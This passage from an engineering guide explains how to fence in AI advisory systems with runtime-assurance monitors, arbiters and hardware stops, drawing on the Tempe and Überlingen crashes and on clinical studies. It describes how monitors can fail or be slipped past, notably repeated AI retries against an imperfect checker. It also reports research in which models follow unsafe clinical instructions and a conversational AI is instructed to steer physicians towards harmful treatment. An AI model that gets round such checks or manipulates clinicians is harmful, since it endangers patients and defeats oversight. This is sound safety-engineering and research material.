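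Rules that depend on time, such as those involving expiry times and restarts, are harder to prove because the solver has to follow sequences of events. If it checks only sequences up to a certain length, the result should be "unknown" unless a further proof covers sequences of every length.

A proof also depends on how people translated the rules into logic and which property they chose to check. The solver can prove that filling always stops when the verified level reaches 9.3 metres, but it can't detect that the vent starts to leak at 9.2 metres or that a worker is misreading the sight glass.

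## Building the part that enforces the order

A solver can prove that the tank's rule has no contradictions, but the pump will keep running past 9.3 metres unless something connected to it applies the rule. Engineers can write the rule into the AI's instructions, put it in separate software that checks the AI's commands, or build it into hardware beside the pump.

### In the instructions, in software or in hardware

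The easiest option is to tell the AI never to recommend filling above 9.3 metres. A study led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, measured how well such reminders work in medicine. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that the researchers used 601 cases to test whether 20 language models would obey unsafe clinical instructions. They generated 501 cases from 50 templates and based the other 100 on a database of hospital records. The models had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some runs included a brief reminder to verify a request, or refer it to someone else, if it conflicted with safety. The researchers varied the wording and repeated the runs, collecting more than 10 million answers.

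The reminders, only a few sentences long, cut the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent, and 19 of the 20 models improved. If an AI at a plant still failed at the lower rate and its errors were independent, it would make at least one potentially harmful choice in ten conflicts about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.899¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). The real rate at a plant could be much higher or lower, because the study used prepared multiple-choice cases. The researchers state that it does not estimate the risk in working hospitals.

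When the researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, the model's answers stayed in one category, such as safe or harmful, in 80.4 per cent of these sets of ten. Some of the other sets switched between safe and harmful, so one safe answer in a test doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe. An earlier Mount Sinai study of false medical details, described by Medical Economics (2025), also found that cautionary prompts reduced errors without eliminating them.

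Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that neither training a model to be safe nor instructing it to be safe puts a barrier between a bad decision and the machine that carries it out. An AI that wrongly puts the tank level at 6 metres can follow its instructions perfectly and still overfill the tank. The instruction is still worth including, because each bad recommendation it prevents is one fewer for the arbiter to catch.

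Separate software can compare the AI's command with verified readings before the command reaches the pump. This program can be small enough for engineers to prove how it will behave, and they don't have to repeat the proof when the AI is updated. However, a fault in anything it shares with the AI can affect both. If they run on the same computer, for example, a crash or an intruder can disable them together, so the checking software should have its own device and power supply.

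The simplest hardware version is a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 9.46 metres. The rule's own stops keep the level at or below 9.45 metres, so the switch acts only if something has gone wrong. Nobody can reprogram it remotely, and it works even when every computer in the plant is down. But it responds only to the level, so it can't replace the full rule, which also depends on whether a crew is working on the supply pipe. The priority modules in nuclear plants use a somewhat more complex ranking but are still simple enough to test thoroughly.

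*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting more of the rule into a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The AI would remain in software and send the chip a short record of each proposed action, including its sender, priority, time and expiry. The chip would block commands that had expired or still needed a person's approval. Simple circuits near the motors would limit force or thrust regardless of what the chip allowed. The proposal is a concept without a prototype or measurements, and it does not resolve how to change the chip's rules during a mission without losing its guarantees.

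The tank needs the full rule in separate software and the float switch as a last defence. The instruction to the AI is easy to add, but the plant's operators should assume that it will sometimes fail.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Software that checks an AI in this way usually follows a design called runtime assurance. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable but less certain one.

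The less trusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS, the collision avoidance system described earlier, took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

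Two documents describe the design in detail. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is an industry standard written mainly for drones, and ASTM lists this edition as active. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), written for NASA, gives preliminary recommendations to inform regulators. Neither document is about chemical tanks, but the design applies well to them.

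The part that enforces the order begins with an input manager, which applies checks like those for verified evidence. It also compares measurements using a known model of how the equipment behaves. At the tank, it would check whether the level is rising at the rate implied by the inflow minus the outflow. Only data that pass these checks may reach the monitor and the backup function. If the monitor inspects the AI's commands directly, they also go through the input manager so that a garbled command can't corrupt the monitor.

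The monitor uses two boundaries. ASTM calls the outer one the predefined bounds, and crossing it means that the design has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the backup function takes over. For the tank, the outer boundary is 9.5 metres and the inner one is 9.3, so every stop has to work within the 20 centimetres between them. The monitor can watch the AI's commands, the equipment or both. Watching the equipment reveals trouble whatever its cause, but watching commands can give much earlier warning. For example, the monitor can detect that a command to fill the tank to 9.7 metres would cross the outer boundary while the level is still at 6 metres.

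When the threshold is crossed, the monitor selects a backup function and the arbiter, which ASTM calls the switch, connects it. The arbiter accepts selections only from the monitor, and exactly one source controls the equipment at any time. The change must not cause damage, which is why the tank's inlet closes over 30 seconds. If several backup functions are available, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk. The fourth clause of the tank's rule is such a scheme.

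ASTM requires the backup function to be ready when it is selected and to keep the equipment within its bounds. The backup may do less than the AI. For example, closing an inlet prevents an overflow, although it also stops the tank from filling. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the backup is safe from every state in which it might have to start. A valve that closes reliably at low pressure but jams at high pressure would fail this test, because high pressure may be the reason for closing it.

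An unlatched system returns control to the AI as soon as the danger signal clears, while a latched system waits for a further condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. Auto GCAS holds its pull-up until the aircraft is on a collision-free path, then returns control to the pilot. The tank's rule is stricter because the level has to stay down for ten minutes and an operator has to restart filling.

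The whole arrangement protects the equipment only where both a monitor and a backup work. If *Mᵢ* is the set of conditions in which monitor *i* can detect trouble, and *Bⱼ* the set in which backup *j* can deal with it, ASTM defines the protected region as

(*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂ ∪ …).

Suppose the level sensors work only above −10 °C and the inlet valve closes reliably only below 40 °C. The AI may then control filling only between those temperatures. The plant would need another backup to use it on a hotter day. The formula counts a condition as protected if any monitor and any backup work there, which isn't quite enough. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable backup.

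ASTM and NASA's guidance differ on how much assurance the AI itself still needs. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design, and lists quicker upgrades as one benefit. Brat and Pai would still require assurance of the AI as a second line of defence. Simple arithmetic supports them. If an AI gives one dangerous command every 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 10,000, a dangerous command gets through about once in 10 million hours. If an upgrade makes the AI give such a command every hour, one gets through about every 10,000 hours, even though the guard hasn't changed. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. After each upgrade, a plant should therefore at least count how often the guard has to act.

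### How early the arbiter has to act

The tank gives an arbiter minutes to respond, but a moving machine may give it less than a second. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no command can save it. The arbiter therefore needs to compare the distance to an obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop:

*m* = *d* − (*vτ* + *v*²/2*a*).

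Here *m* is the safety margin, *d* the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *τ* the reaction delay and *a* the deceleration under braking. The car travels *vτ* before the brakes take effect and *v*²/(2*a*) while they slow it to a stop. The arbiter must act before *m* falls below zero.

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a delay of half a second, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow. On a road that allows braking at 6 m/s², it needs another 33 metres to stop, or about 43 metres in total. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the total is about 77 metres. The limit therefore depends on the road's grip, and a grip reading has to pass the same checks as any other verified evidence.

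If the arbiter overestimates grip, the car may not stop in time. Suppose the arbiter assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² and starts to act 43.3 metres from the obstacle, but the road allows only 3 m/s². The car will still be travelling at √(400 − 2 × 3 × 33.3) ≈ 14 m/s when it hits. When nobody can verify the grip, the arbiter should assume the lower value, just as the tank's rule treats an unknown level as full. The car may then have to slow down before any obstacle appears. If its sensors reach only 43 metres ahead, its highest safe speed at 3 m/s² is a little under 15 m/s.

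The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. Stopping from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3.8 seconds, including the delay. A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s covers 19 metres in that time, so the arbiter would have to act at 62 metres instead of 43.

Acting well before the margin runs out protects against such errors but causes more false interventions. The designers of Auto GCAS based their compromise on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because a pilot who was paying attention would already have pulled up by then.

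### Switching, correcting or asking again

When a command fails its check, the arbiter can switch to a backup, change the command to the nearest safe one, or send the AI the limits and ask for another proposal.

Switching is the easiest to verify because engineers can prepare a few fixed manoeuvres and test them in advance. The F-16 version of Auto GCAS has only one, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. If that manoeuvre is safe from every state in which it can start, the pilot's earlier commands don't matter. But the change is abrupt and interrupts the task. A car that can only respond with full braking will be unpleasant to ride in and may surprise the driver behind.

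Correcting a command is gentler. Among all the commands that keep the equipment safe, the software picks the one closest to what the AI asked for. A common method limits how fast the safety margin may shrink as it gets smaller. Take a car 60 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, on the road with good grip. Its margin is 60 − 43.3 = 16.7 metres. The AI wants to hold its speed, which would use up the margin at 20 metres a second. Suppose the software lets the margin shrink each second by no more than its current size, which is 16.7 metres. Losing 1 m/s of speed shortens the stopping distance by *τ* + *v*/*a* ≈ 3.8 metres, so the car must brake at

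(20 − 16.7) / 3.8 ≈ 0.9 m/s².

The passengers would hardly notice. A switching design would have let the car continue for another 0.8 seconds and then braked at 6 m/s².

This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the car and on each correction leaving another safe command available. The calculation also needs more computing power than a switch. The nearest safe command may not make sense. If an AI asks for a valve to be half open when the plant is safe only with it fully open or fully closed, the nearest safe setting could be either. The method works well at the tank, where the AI proposes a stopping level and the rule already keeps that level between 8 and 9.3 metres.

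In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe a trusted checker that examines the AI's proposed action. If the action breaks a limit, the checker tells the AI which limits apply and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal passes the same check, the checker accepts it. Otherwise, the checker uses a prepared safe action.

The system's action is provably always safe under three assumptions: the checker never passes an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the equipment is operating in the conditions the checker was designed for. The system can use only the original proposal, the revised proposal or the prepared action. Both proposals must pass the check, and the prepared action is safe by assumption, so the proof doesn't require the AI to be competent or honest.

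But the proof treats the situation as fixed while the AI recalculates. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres during a one-second retry, so a retry is safe only if the margin exceeds 20 metres. The car in the example above, with 16.7 metres left, would have to brake instead. Retries also need a limit, and the published method allows only one. If a real checker wrongly passes one unsafe proposal in 1,000, an AI that may try 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of getting one through.

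In a simulation with an obstacle the AI had missed, cars using the retry completed 29 of 39 routes. They succeeded when the planning software moved them into another lane before they reached the point where the checker would brake. Bansal and colleagues contrast this with tests in another simulator, where the guarded cars never hit the obstacle but always ended in an emergency stop. The two simulators used different driving software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the retry.

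| Response | What its safety depends on | Main cost | Use at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup | A backup that works from every state in which it may start | An abrupt change that interrupts the task | Closing the inlet at 9.3 metres |
| Correct the command | An accurate model, and a safe command always within reach | More computing, and sometimes a useless compromise | Lowering a proposed stopping level of 9.7 metres |
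| Ask the AI again | A sound check, and a backup ready before time runs out | Delay | Revising a delivery plan hours ahead |

One system can use all three. At the tank, the arbiter can request a new delivery plan in the morning, correct a stopping level at noon and close the inlet when the level reaches 9.3 metres.

### How the design fails

A guard that depends on the AI's data can fail together with the AI. Brat and Pai recommend that no condition that disables the watched system should also disable the monitor or the backup. Sensor voting helps with single faults, but it can't help a monitor that receives its readings only after the AI has processed them. At the tank, an AI that cleans the level data by removing values it classifies as unlikely might remove the 9.3-metre reading that should stop the pump.

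Bansal and colleagues analyse this problem as a chain of calculations in a driverless car. They prove that the monitor loses its guarantee if it uses the output of any learned step that the AI's obstacle detector also depends on, because one fault can then cause errors in both. They let the monitor use the AI's estimate of where the lanes are, since the AI doesn't use that estimate to find obstacles. This stopped the monitor from braking hard for objects beside the car's lane. In simulations with such an object, the car completed seven of ten routes with the lane estimate and one of ten without it, with no collisions either way.

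This is a useful gain, but "independent" here means only that the AI doesn't calculate either output from the other. Both come from the same network and sensors, so a dirty lens could spoil both. The study also assumes that sensors never fail, obstacles don't move and the lane estimates are correct. Bansal and colleagues show that when lane and obstacle detection fail together, their design can be riskier than one whose monitor ignores the AI's lanes. For the tank, where a false stop does little harm, the monitor should use no AI output.

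Late switching often results from counting only part of the delay. ASTM requires designers to measure everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the laser sensor supplied data twice a second, so a car at 20 m/s could travel 10 metres between measurements. If an arbiter is designed for a total delay of half a second but the sensor alone can take that long, no time is left for the computer and the brakes. With a true delay of one second, a car that starts to act at 43.3 metres on a good road hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

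An arbiter can also switch back and forth too often. Suppose the tank's pump stopped at 9.30 metres and restarted at 9.29, and the level rose and fell at five centimetres a minute. The pump would start 150 times an hour, which could soon ruin the motor. Widening the gap between the two levels to 30 centimetres reduces this to five starts an hour, and the rule's ten-minute wait reduces it further. An arbiter for a car can avoid the problem by correcting commands smoothly, but a pump that is either on or off needs the gap.

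A backup that nobody tests may have failed long before anyone needs it. Suppose the inlet valve develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If staff test it once a year, it will be out of order about 5 per cent of the time, because a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. The monitor should be checked regularly too. Hobbs and colleagues mention "heartbeat" signals, which each part sends regularly to show it is working. If the monitor's heartbeat stops, the tank's arbiter should close the inlet, since nothing is left to detect an overflow.

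### The disconnected brakes in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The designers had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

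The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking that its manufacturer had already developed and tested, but Uber had arranged for this to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. According to the NTSB, Uber was concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's.

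Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system active. The NTSB reports that the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with about 39 in the actual crash. Although Volvo was simulating its own product, the results are strong evidence that the disconnected system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

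That left only the person behind the wheel as a backup, and they were looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety management. ASTM allows a human to serve as the backup function, but a human backup also has to be ready when selected, and someone who has watched a car drive itself for hours without trouble may not be. After the crash, Uber changed its system so that Volvo's braking stayed active during tests.

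A technician might bypass the arbiter by connecting a laptop directly to the pump, or an installer might do so by giving the AI a second network route for convenience. Every route to the pump should pass through the arbiter. If maintenance requires a bypass, an alarm should stay on in the control room until the bypass ends, and the float switch should stay connected.

### Robots run by large models

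A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can make mistakes that no limit on speed or force will prevent, such as gently placing a soft toy on a hot stove. Kim and colleagues therefore propose two separate guards. A decision gate checks the robot's plan before the robot moves, and can reject the plan or ask the user to clarify. An action gate limits the robot's movements, and every command to the motors must pass through it.

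The two gates have to work together. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The action gate would keep the pan a metre from the child, although 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid an ordinary collision. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. The decision gate stops the plan only if the action gate can't maintain that distance. A simple ban on hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. This is the same problem as naming a safe state for equipment that can't simply stop.

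The action gate is easier to trust than the decision gate because engineers can state distances and forces exactly and test whether the gate enforces them. The decision gate may need a large model of its own to judge whether a plan makes sense. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may share training data with the one it checks and make the same mistakes. It may also be slow, so they suggest that the action gate restrict movement while the decision gate is working. Their paper argues for a design but doesn't test it, so we don't know how many bad plans a decision gate would catch. A plant should treat the decision gate's approval as useful advice and rely on the action gate for anything that could injure someone.

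### What law and safety standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its control system must also record data about safety-related decisions.

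An AI that could raise the tank's stopping level above 9.3 metres would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, but one that can only lower it within fixed limits fits them well. The regulation mainly concerns new machinery, but a substantial modification can bring an older machine under it, so an owner who adds an AI to an existing machine should check whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

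If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. A conventional arbiter doesn't require this assessment merely because it receives commands from an AI. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason, as well as a technical one, to keep machine learning out of the arbiter.

Technical standards support the same approach. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they may fail. At the second level, a function that plants use only occasionally may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed. The standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at this level or higher. *Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2024 as TR 5469, describes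 how conventional safety functions can supervise equipment controlled by AI. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, and the two bodies have begun work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to go further.

According to Bansal and colleagues, the safety standards for road vehicles and aviation software prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable information from machine learning. Their monitor uses an AI's lane estimates, so a manufacturer that adopted it would have to persuade a certifier that their proof justifies an exception. A monitor that ignores the AI's estimates needs no exception but causes more unnecessary braking.

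## Deciding what people may overrule

The tank's rule lets an operator cancel the AI's lower stopping level but not keep filling past 9.3 metres. Other equipment needs different limits on what people may overrule, depending on how much time they have, what they can see and how well they could do the job themselves.

### Three arrangements

A plant can require a person to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. This suits the tank's delivery plan, which the AI proposes in the morning for trucks that arrive in the afternoon. But approval is only useful if the person really checks the recommendation. If a check takes three minutes, one operator can handle 20 recommendations an hour. An AI that produces 60 an hour will cause either a queue, as Waymo's confirmation requests did in the blackout, or approvals given without thought.

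A plant can also let the automation act and let a person override it, as a pilot can override Auto GCAS. This is fast because nobody has to approve each action, but the person has to notice a problem without being asked. They also need the skill to take over by hand, which fades when the automation rarely fails.

The third option is to rank automated advice above a person's instruction. Airliners have flown this way for years. This ranking suits decisions that leave no time for discussion, provided the machine has better measurements than the person giving the instruction.

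| Arrangement | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each recommendation | Enough for a full check before the situation changes | Evidence that doesn't come from the AI | Able to decide without the AI |
| A person may override | Enough to notice and act before the harm is done | A display of what the automation is doing and will do next | Able to take over at any moment |
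| Automated advice outranks a person's instruction | Too little for people to discuss it | Better measurements than the person has | Trained to follow the advice at once |

Engineers can choose between them by comparing the time a person would need with the time until harm. At 9.3 metres, the tank is four minutes from its limit. If the operator needs three minutes to get a report from the sight glass, 30 seconds to decide and 30 seconds to close the inlet, no time is left for a mistake. Approval therefore works for the morning's plan, but at 9.3 metres the arbiter has to act by itself.

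### How aircraft avoid each other

Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, or ACAS in international rules. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a US Federal Aviation Administration lesson on a 2002 collision, the system sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when that time falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet a minute. The pilots have about five seconds to respond.

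If both aircraft have the equipment, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The safety of each crew's advice therefore depends on what the other crew does. Suppose the two aircraft start at the same height and the advised rate is 1,500 feet a minute. In the 30 seconds left after the crews react, each aircraft moves about 750 feet, ignoring the few seconds it takes to build up speed. If both crews comply, they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one stays level, the gap is 750 feet. If one does the opposite of its advice at the same rate, the gap is zero because both aircraft move in the same direction.

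Two crews who both did the opposite of their advisories would also pass 1,500 feet apart. The danger comes when one crew follows its advisory and the other follows something else.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed near the town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows that few safeguards were working in the control room. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the direct telephone lines and the visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times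 to call Zurich. Meanwhile, the Zurich controller was moving between two screens to deal with a late arrival at another airport.

With 43 seconds left, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, just as its crew pushed the nose down, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain complied. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the system said to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller then repeated the instruction and said the other aircraft was on the Tupolev's right, though it was on the left.

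The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller was busy with the late arrival and didn't hear them. The two aircraft descended together and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller's instruction was late, and the aircraft were already too close by the time it ended. The BFU still found that it would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. The aircraft would normally also have separated if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

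Each crew was obeying its own precedence rule rather than being careless. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its training on US guidance that told crews to follow the TCAS advisory. International rules did not settle the conflict, because they left pilots free to use their "best judgement", and the TCAS manual described the system as a backup to air traffic control. Parties that have to coordinate need the same precedence rule, so a plant that gives its operators one ranking and its contractors another has the same weakness.

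TCAS could reverse an advisory in flight, but only under certain conditions, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less. BFU found that the conditions were never met while both aircraft were descending.

### The rule since then

In October 2002, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller had told them. The European rule, as given in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

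The exception allows a pilot not to follow an advisory, but it doesn't allow the pilot to do the opposite. EUROCONTROL (2002), the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, describes two incidents that show why. In each, a Boeing 737 at its maximum permitted height received an advisory to climb. One pilot judged that climbing was impossible and descended towards an aircraft that was descending on its own advisory. The other climbed about 100 feet, which was all the aircraft could manage, and this increased the gap between the two aircraft.

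SERA.11014 also bars the controller from trying to change an aircraft's path from the time the pilot reports an advisory until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart, and becomes responsible again only after acknowledging that the crew has returned to its clearance, or is returning and has accepted a new one. As long as the messages get through, the pilot and controller agree at every moment on which of them is in charge.

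Coordination is the best argument for this ranking, because a controller who doesn't know about the advisories can't give an instruction that fits them. But that argument doesn't cover encounters in which only one aircraft receives an advisory, which made up 84 per cent of those in *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's 2021 study of radar records for EUROCONTROL. In those encounters, the case for the ranking has to rest on TCAS's better data. According to EUROCONTROL's 2002 bulletin, controllers' radar updated every four to ten seconds and showed height in steps of 100 feet, so the displayed height of a manoeuvring aircraft could be wrong by as much as 500 feet. TCAS updated every second, in steps of 25 feet for suitably equipped aircraft.

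The advisory also takes precedence over what pilots see. In another of the bulletin's cases, a Boeing 747 pilot ignored an advisory to climb because the other aircraft was in view, and the airline's procedures at the time gave priority to what pilots saw. The two aircraft reportedly missed each other by ten metres. A pilot may also be looking at the wrong aircraft.

According to a later letter from EUROCONTROL, the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots comply. This strongly supports the ranking, but it doesn't justify putting AI above people in general. Like the tank's level stop, TCAS does one narrow job that engineers can test, and it measures what it gives advice about, whereas the advisory AI took its figure from a log entry.

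### How often pilots follow it

The rule is clear, but pilots often don't follow it. Drozdowski and Michalski examined a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Eight seconds after an advisory, crews had followed it correctly in 38 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent the response was too weak, in 4 per cent it was excessive, and in 34 per cent the aircraft was moving the wrong way.

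A crew that did exactly what the standard assumes could still fail the eight-second test. After a five-second reaction, an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute at the expected acceleration, for a total of 8.1 seconds. Radar delays helped the crews, because they could add up to three seconds before the clock started. At 12 seconds, 55 per cent of advisories had been followed and 18 per cent of aircraft were moving the wrong way.

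Some responses counted as "the wrong way" are also much more serious than others. Two-thirds of all advisories told crews to level off, often when the controller had separated the aircraft properly and one was merely climbing fast towards its assigned height. Crews did the opposite for about 40 per cent of level-off advisories, climbing or descending faster. They did the opposite for between 6 and 20 per cent of advisories to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen.

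Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) report the full study in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, now in a revised edition. They removed duplicates, examined 1,176 first advisories and added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. The results still varied with the method and type of advisory, and in the worst cases only a third of responses were correct. Airline pilots did better than cargo, military and business crews. The original article could not determine whether poor responses reduced safety, but the revised study found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when crews complied and closer when they didn't.

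Other counts are lower. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights in which roughly 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36 per cent for follow-up alarms. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, put the share of advisories not followed at 15 per cent. These numbers don't show a trend, because pilots' reports and radar tracks measure different things. A pilot who responded two seconds late may remember having complied.

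In the survey, pilots' main reason for not following an advisory was that they could see traffic. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, also lists surprise, contradictory instructions and worries about the aircraft's performance. Lack of practice probably contributes. The radar study found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year can expect one about every eight years. That is too rare for pilots to learn the skill from experience, and simulators don't fully make up for it. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that only about 30 per cent of training covered some of the more demanding advisories, in which aircraft have to cross each other's altitude.

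Manufacturers have responded by giving pilots less to do. Airbus offers autopilot and flight director functions that help crews carry out an advisory, and another function that prevents some unnecessary advisories. Plants should likewise connect a machine's output directly to the equipment when it has to take priority over a person's instruction, rather than rely on somebody to obey it quickly, which is why the tank's arbiter closes the inlet itself.

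### Whether people catch bad AI advice

When a person approves an AI's recommendations, the worry is that they will accept bad advice, rather than ignore good advice as with TCAS. Experiments in medicine give very different estimates of how often people accept bad advice.

The most reassuring study took place in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to each treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a chart, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their doses. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and two of the six that each physician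 saw were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

When asked whether they would stop a recommendation that a machine was about to carry out, physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe ones and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Counting those who asked for a senior opinion, the figure for unsafe recommendations was 92 per cent.

The study's conditions made unsafe advice easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the AI on patients, and committed to a dose before they saw its advice. The errors were extreme, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe, which should have kept the physicians alert. In ordinary use, bad advice would be much rarer. Suppose 10 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe and the same rates apply. Physicians would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones, or roughly 35 safe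 recommendations for each unsafe one. A hospital would be tempted to discourage stopping, and physicians might then miss four or five unsafe recommendations instead of two. Some of the 287 stops would be reasonable disagreements, though, since doctors don't agree on the best doses for sepsis.

Two smaller findings matter for designing approvals. Physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised strange doses without investigating them, which won't catch an unsafe dose that looks normal. Following a script, the nurse also tried to talk each physician out of one decision. This changed the decision in only 5 per cent of cases, but those included two junior physicians who went from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

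Nursing students did much worse when the AI was wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 students and 12 licensed nurses in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each person viewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They worked with no AI help, with the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, with its notes on the relevant data, or with both.

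Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent on the researchers' measure, even though the evidence needed to reject the prediction was on the same screen. The notes barely helped, even when they didn't support the prediction, because people followed the red bar that displayed it. Nearly all the participants were still in training, so experienced nurses might resist wrong predictions better. But the setting is closer to ordinary use than the simulated ward in one respect, because a busy person sees a number next to the data before forming an opinion.

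Both of those studies used fixed advice, but a conversational model can also argue for its recommendation. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made a series of decisions about real, anonymised cases with the help of an AI model. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to steer them towards the correct option in one condition and towards a harmful one in the other. A panel of experts had agreed on both options beforehand.

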